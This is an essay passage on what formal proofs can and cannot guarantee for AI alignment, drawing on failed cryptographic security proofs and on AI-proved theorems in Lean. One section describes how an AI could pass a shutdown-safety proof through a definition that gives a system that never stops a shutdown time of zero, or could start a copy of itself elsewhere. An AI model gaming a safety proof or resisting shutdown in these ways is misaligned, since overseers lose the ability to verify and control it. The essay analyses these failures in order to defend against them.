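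They also chose the limits on the players' abilities partly to make a proof possible. The main theorem is interesting only if the attacker can solve linear equations but not the whole game, yet an ordinary laptop can solve games of this kind with thousands of options. A second version uses a more realistic limit. A guard divides units of different strengths between two targets, and the best strategies depend on whether the units can be split into two equally strong halves, which is an NP-hard problem when there are many units. If an equal split exists, the guard's best strategy uses it, so advice that reveals her strategy also solves the problem for the attacker.

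The word "harmful" is also misleading. Suppose that before the advice, the guard protected the house and the shop equally often while the burglar always went for the shop, so she lost 1.5 a night. Public advice cuts her loss to 0.75. By the theorem's definition, the AI has helped the burglar as much as possible, because he can work out his best strategy, but the guard is much better off. She loses only the chance to profit from his mistakes.

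### Proofs that encryption is safe

Cryptographers have the longest experience of proving things about vague concepts in the presence of adversaries. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined what it means for encryption to keep a message secret. A scheme is semantically secure if seeing the encrypted message doesn't help an eavesdropper feasibly work out anything about the original. They proved that a scheme has this property if it passes a simpler test, in which an adversary picks two messages, receives one of them encrypted and has to guess which it is. The scheme passes if no feasible method guesses noticeably better than a coin toss.

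The definition of semantic security ruled out every public-key encryption scheme that always encrypts the same message in the same way. Anyone can encrypt a message with such a scheme, but only the recipient can read it. An eavesdropper who expects either "attack" or "retreat" can therefore encrypt both words herself and see which one matches the message she intercepted. She can do this however hard the scheme is to decrypt, so semantically secure public-key encryption has to include some randomness.

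The definition also gave engineers quantities to estimate. A modern statement specifies how long the adversary may compute, how many questions she may ask, and how far her chance of success may exceed one half (written ε). If an attack on one user has a one-in-a-billion chance of success, an attacker who can target a million users for about the same effort has roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking into at least one account. Early definitions covered only a single user, so they did not account for this risk.

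A security proof is conditional. It shows that anyone who breaks the scheme could also do something experts believe is infeasible, such as factoring very large numbers. In *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), Koblitz and Menezes argued that the theorem-and-proof style often has limited relevance to real security and leads to misleading papers. Their survey *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019) describes how attackers broke many schemes that had security proofs.

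In 2009 Yehuda Lindell proved that Bluetooth pairing, which nearly every phone uses, was secure. When two devices pair, each sends the other a point on a curve, with x and y coordinates, and combines the point it receives with its own secret number to get a shared key. Both devices then display a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the numbers match. Lindell's proof treated the points as abstract objects and assumed that the six digits depended on the whole point, but in real devices they depended only on x. In 2018 Eli Biham and Lior Neumann intercepted the points and replaced each y with 0. The six digits still matched, and one time in four both devices computed a key of zero, which the attackers also knew. The attack worked on all implementations. A proof checker would not have prevented it, because the proof described a slightly different procedure from the one in the devices,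 and a checker cannot verify that a formal description matches the real system.

For more than a decade, security proofs for TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, alternated with attacks on it. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that its way of combining encryption with authentication was secure, and assured users that current implementations were safe. His proof left out the padding that fills messages up to a fixed length. In 2003 other researchers recovered parts of messages by sending altered copies and timing the rejections, which revealed whether the padding or the authentication had failed. Engineers changed the protocol in 2006, and in 2011 Kenneth Paterson and two colleagues proved a stronger property for the new version, assuming that attackers cannot tell why a message was rejected. In 2013 Paterson and a student broke it by measuring a much smaller difference in timing. They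 wrote that their attack did not contradict the proof but limited its relevance to practice. The latest version, from 2018, no longer encrypts this way.

Sometimes a definition fails because people find new uses for a scheme. The standard definition for digital signatures, from 1984, requires that nobody can forge another person's signature. Nobody at the time worried that someone might claim another person's signature as their own. Suppose Alice signs her number in an online lottery and wins. With some schemes that meet the definition, Bob can create his own key under which her signature also counts as his, and collect the prize first. In 2015 researchers found that the same trick would have let an attacker impersonate any website through a draft protocol of Let's Encrypt, which issues website security certificates. Its designers fixed the protocol before anyone used it.

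Koblitz and Menezes are especially critical of assumptions that researchers invent to complete a proof. Breaking one public-key scheme was supposed to require solving a new kind of equation, which its designers expected to take around 2⁸⁰ steps. Other researchers recovered the secret key in 5 minutes for one choice of settings and 30 minutes for another. In the worst cases, the assumption is little more than the claim that the scheme is secure, and Shah's complaint about passing the buck applies exactly to such a proof.

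Koblitz and Menezes still think proofs are useful. Writing a proof forces designers to describe a protocol completely, and the proof rules out some kinds of attack, so testers can concentrate on the rest. When designers get stuck on a proof, the difficulty sometimes reveals a weakness they can repair. Attackers benefit too, since they can see from a proof which attacks are not worth trying.

Cryptographers recover from bad definitions because many of the people who break schemes publish what they find. Recovering from a bad definition of alignment may be harder, since people may not notice when a trained system exploits a gap in it.

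### What the names carry over

*Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976) describes programmers who call part of a program UNDERSTAND or GOAL and then believe, because of the label, that it understands or has goals. McDermott called such labels "wishful mnemonics". He suggested calling the program's main loop G0034 instead, and seeing whether its author could still convince anyone that it understood something. *wishful mnemonics* (2023), a blog post, describes how Melanie Mitchell used the phrase for one of several common fallacies about AI.

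The same test works on theorems. "Most arrangements of the rewards favour states with more G0034" is a statement about average best rewards, and few people would find it frightening. As Thorstad points out, an agent that wants to be in the best position to save the whales also seeks "power" in this sense. If Young's formula for deception were called G0034, nobody would call the gardener who announced its plans deceptive. Anyone using the formula to detect deception would first have to explain what else a system must do to count as deceptive.

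The word "can" may mislead in the same way. When a theorem shows that optimizing a proxy "can" go badly wrong, as with heavy-tailed errors, it usually means that some bad case exists. Such results, like the certification trilemma, describe the worst case and are not forecasts of what typically happens.

But the worst case can be the right one to study when something is searching for it. Biham and Neumann's trick would almost never happen by accident, since a random error is very unlikely to set both y coordinates to exactly 0, but it mattered because attackers look for such cases. A powerful optimizer may likewise seek out the hidden spike in Cross and colleagues' value function. Whether a worst-case theorem about alignment is alarming therefore depends on whether training, or the trained system, pushes towards the bad case, which has to be established separately.

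Giving up familiar names would not solve the problem, because a theorem about G0034 doesn't help anyone decide what to build. But a familiar name needs a justification. Goldwasser and Micali could justify theirs because their definition starts from the ordinary idea that an encrypted message should teach an eavesdropper nothing, and makes precise what counts as learning something. That justification covers an eavesdropper who sees only the encrypted text. Attackers of TLS also measured how long the replies took, and they learned parts of the messages without refuting any theorem.

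## Choosing what to prove when AI can prove theorems

Until recently, anyone who turned a worry about AI into an exact statement still had to find a proof, which could take years. In autumn 2026, AI systems made finding proofs much easier. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof came with a certificate from the proof checker Lean, and that almost no human yet understood any of the 372 results.

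On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean code and that independent mathematicians had verified every step with several proof checkers by the next day. The method also settles the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

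Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's reaction that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". This suggests trying to solve alignment by stating the problem exactly and giving the statement to a model to prove. ARC's no-coincidence conjecture, for example, is exact enough for a model to work on today. But a proof of it would show only that certain coincidences always have checkable explanations, and somebody would still have to connect that to the behaviour of a chatbot.

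### A short statement and a long proof

Häggström (2026) notes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that some experts accepted the Riemann proof within two days, although the AI's explanation of it runs to more than 250,000 pages. They could do so because the hypothesis is one sentence long. It states that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some that are easy to find, lie on one line. To know what the 17 million lines of the Lean proof establish, a reader has to check Lean's version of that sentence and the definitions it uses, which mathematicians had agreed on long before.

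In the announcement quoted in *Re* (Borretti, 2026), Alpöge also wrote that he and Claude had formalized the arguments "without assumptions". But a theorem about a chatbot has to assume something about the chatbot's training, the people who judge it and the situations it will meet. Lean checks that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and it doesn't check whether the assumptions are true. If a model is told to prove a system safe and can choose the assumptions, it can choose whichever ones make the proof short.

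Software is an easier case. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude and the company Theorem had produced machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after repairing bugs. Verifying a single operating-system kernel, seL4, had taken 20 person-years. One of the new proofs shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It helped that programmers already agreed on what a memory error is, whereas nobody has a comparable definition of the ways an assistant can fail its user.

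Even a proof about software covers only what its specification mentions. Agarwal's example of a proper guarantee was a sorting program that provably puts every list in order. But a program that always returns an empty list also meets that specification, since an empty list is in order. *DafnyCert* (2026) defines a specification as weak if two programs that meet it can return different outputs for the same valid input. The sorting specification is weak because, given 3, 1, 2, the sorting program returns 1, 2, 3 and the other returns an empty list. Also requiring the output to contain the same items as the input fixes this.

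This test is less useful for alignment. Two good assistants will answer the same question differently, so a sensible definition of alignment has to be weak in this sense, and somebody has to decide which differences matter.

### The system that never stops

People usually state their worries about AI in ordinary language, so these have to be translated into Lean, increasingly by an AI. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows how the argument can change in translation. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The faulty proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. The model instead worked out the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. The theorem is true,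 but the Lean check doesn't support the original argument.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof, released in September 2026, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the English paper controls a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version needs five. Elsewhere the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. Lean did certify the theorem itself, and the researchers do not claim that the paper's argument is wrong, only that Lean's check does not cover it.

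A company that wants a safety guarantee can tolerate differences inside the proof, since it relies only on the conclusion. A mistranslated conclusion is far worse, and Bastounis and colleagues give an example. An author defines n as the smallest whole number for which some equation has no solution in whole numbers. If the equation is x + y = n, no such number exists, because x = n and y = 0 always solve it. But Lean's usual function for the smallest member of a set of whole numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so Lean will accept theorems about an n that doesn't exist.

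The same convention could certify an AI that ignores its off switch. Suppose a company wants a proof that its system shuts down within ten steps of a stop order. An AI writes the definition

T(s) = the smallest n for which the system is off n steps after a stop order in situation s

and then proves the theorem

T(s) ≤ 10 for every situation s.

If a system never shuts down, the set of steps at which it is off is empty, so Lean gives T(s) the value 0, the lowest possible value and less than 10. The proof takes a few lines, and the checker accepts it. The company then reads in the English summary that the system always shuts down within ten steps. The name "shutdown time" for T is a wishful mnemonic of the kind McDermott described. If the company searches for the most productive system that has such a proof, it may well choose one that never shuts down, because that system gets more done.

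Someone who knows Lean well would notice the flaw and restate the theorem so that, for every s, there exists an n of at most 10 such that the system is off n steps after the order. This excludes the system that never stops, but it still admits one that first starts a copy of itself on another computer and one that switches itself back on at step eleven. The new version is technically sound, but "off" still means less than the company intended.

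Mathematicians have had this trouble with much simpler objects. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, use the example of Euler's formula, which states that a solid with flat faces has

corners − edges + faces = 2.

For a cube, vertices minus edges plus faces is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Euler wasn't thinking of such shapes in 1750 and had no vocabulary for excluding them, and mathematicians needed about another century to find a definition that did. DeMillo and Lipton expect AI systems to misread conjectures in similar ways and produce valid proofs of the wrong statement.

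Their article is a polemic, and parts of it are already out of date. The Riemann proof has refuted their forecast that formal provers would always fail on truly interesting theorems. They also argue that a proof nobody can read is useless because it conveys only one bit, verified or not. That is a fair objection in mathematics, where people want to understand why a theorem is true. For a safety guarantee, one reliable bit would be very valuable, provided that the theorem states the right property.

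They also worry about bugs in proof checkers, which matter more for alignment than for number theory. In the summer of 2026, AI agents exposed bugs in Lean, and Lean accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about sequences of whole numbers. An independent checker missed the error too. Running several checkers, as the mathematicians did for the Riemann proof, reduces this risk unless the checkers share a flaw. The worry is greater for alignment because a system that proves a theorem about its own safety, or its successor's, might have an interest in the result, while nobody supposes that Claude had one in the Riemann hypothesis.

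### Testing a definition

Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always tell whether a definition like that of n defines anything, even with access to a solver for Turing's halting problem. Like Rice's theorem, this result rules out only a general method, so people can still inspect a particular definition. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) recommends reviewing specifications carefully and testing them, for instance by fuzzing (trying many automatically generated inputs).

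Before proving anything about its own system, the company with the off switch could test its definition on a case where everybody knows the answer, by asking the AI to prove that a system that never stops fails the definition. With the flawed version of T, the AI would find a proof that such a system meets it. The company could also ask for the strangest system that still meets the definition, as the breaker does in the game about latent knowledge. Strong provers should be good at this, and it may be one of their best uses in alignment. A person still has to recognize that the system with the copy on another computer is a failure.

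AI systems have done badly at judging whether translations are faithful. In the spring of 2026 Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, and it had relied mainly on other AI systems to check the translations. Meta claimed to have translated 56 percent of the statements in one of the books, but Bastounis and colleagues quote a member of the Lean community who examined it and could not find one translated statement without a fatal error. Experts caught these errors quickly, but they would find it much harder to check something as long as the Riemann proof with definitions as unfamiliar as those in a theorem about alignment are likely to be.

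### Theory as a filter

Resolution plans to prove that methods such as debate lead to safe behaviour under stated assumptions about training, and then to bring actual training as close to those assumptions as it can. This does not require stating the whole alignment problem, and Resolution does not aim to prove guarantees about neural networks. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, proposed AI safety via debate, and his co-founders include Daniel Murfet, who left a tenured post in pure mathematics to apply a theory of learning to alignment. They wrote in their founding post, published under the name Sequent, that they will probably have to settle for much less than the ideal, in which people prove a design for superintelligence safe before building it.

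They also want to use proofs to filter research by AI agents. Suppose agents propose 1,000 alignment methods, ten of which would work. If an experiment passes all the good methods and a tenth of the bad ones, 109 methods remain, ten of them good. If each method must also have a proof in a simplified model, and a tenth of the remaining bad ones pass that test too, about 20 remain, ten of them good. This assumes that the two filters make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on the same poor definition of deception, a method that exploits the definition will pass both.

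Theory can also cover cases that experiments cannot. Irving said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that when current models debate, their accuracy drops sharply after a few steps, whereas people can debate for hours. Experiments on these models therefore reveal little about a debate between superintelligent ones. A theorist can model such debaters mathematically and work out who wins. Irving said nobody can yet prove that the methods companies now use would succeed, even in a toy model of this kind.

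He would count it as success to be able to tell a company that, given a particular obstacle, one algorithm provably fails and another provably works. His example of an obstacle is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes found in experiments where people debated physics questions. The problem was then easy to describe in theory, and the later theorems on debate are attempts to overcome it. Neither step required defining human values.

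Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, is more hopeful than Irving. Claude was able to work unsupervised for weeks and produce 175,000 Lean files, and Snider thinks similar persistence might make sense of the billions of features inside a neural network. He thinks it lucky that AI became superhuman at research before it could act freely in the world. A commenter replied that this helps only if there is something to find, and expects a superhuman alignment researcher to report that alignment, in the sense people need, "isn't even a thing". Snider also overlooks that Claude's persistence succeeded because Lean rejects wrong steps in a proof, and no checker does the same for wrong explanations of what a network is doing.

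### Knowing what is worth proving

Resolution's founders share some of these doubts. They write that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that models do not yet have the judgement of the best human researchers. They are not confident that automated research will work in time, even if the AI systems are not scheming. Citing *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and others, they warn that some mistakes are very hard to catch when research depends on taste.

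Baig, Joren and Benton tried to measure that taste in August 2026 with a test called TASTE. Models chose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals, and were scored on how often they agreed with experts. The best model agreed 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for humans. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Random guessing would match the experts on about 46 of the 92 pairs, give or take five, and 60 percent is about 55 pairs, so even the August result is weak evidence of any taste. The experts' choices are also an imperfect standard, since other people would match them only about three times in four.

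In the month when AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, leading models did no better than chance at picking the more promising safety proposal. Training may explain part of this gap. Developers can reward a model for every proof that a checker accepts, and the checker is almost never wrong. For definitions and proposals, they have only people's opinions. A model trained hard to match a limited set of opinions is optimizing a proxy, so the quality of its work rises and then falls, as Gao and colleagues measured.

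RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, is a new nonprofit whose leaders include cryptographers. It intends to look for definitions as cryptographers do, developing them alongside mechanisms, so that a new protocol might reveal the right concept and an impossibility result might show that the problem needs restating. Fast provers suit this method. A researcher who proposes a definition of deception could check the same day whether any useful system avoids deception in that sense, whether the definition counts a thermostat as deceptive, and which theorems fail if she drops one condition. Carnap's test of fruitfulness, which used to take a field decades to apply, would become much quicker, but people would still have to judge how similar the definition is to the ordinary concept.

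Irving and Yudkowsky disagree partly about whether that is fast enough. They debated at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, and gustaf (2026) published the debate as *Transcript*. Yudkowsky suggested that aligning superintelligence is beyond current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. Yudkowsky's later comment on the Riemann proof gives one reason for pessimism, because people can also test whether they have made AI better at building AI. If he is right, the methods that proved the hypothesis will immediately speed up the construction of stronger systems, while the choice of definitions, which nobody can test in that way, will continue at nearer its old pace. Irving is more hopeful about what research can achieve, but he does not think there is time to spare. Asked when would be the right time to slow AI development down, he answered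 "Now", then corrected himself and said it had been some time ago.
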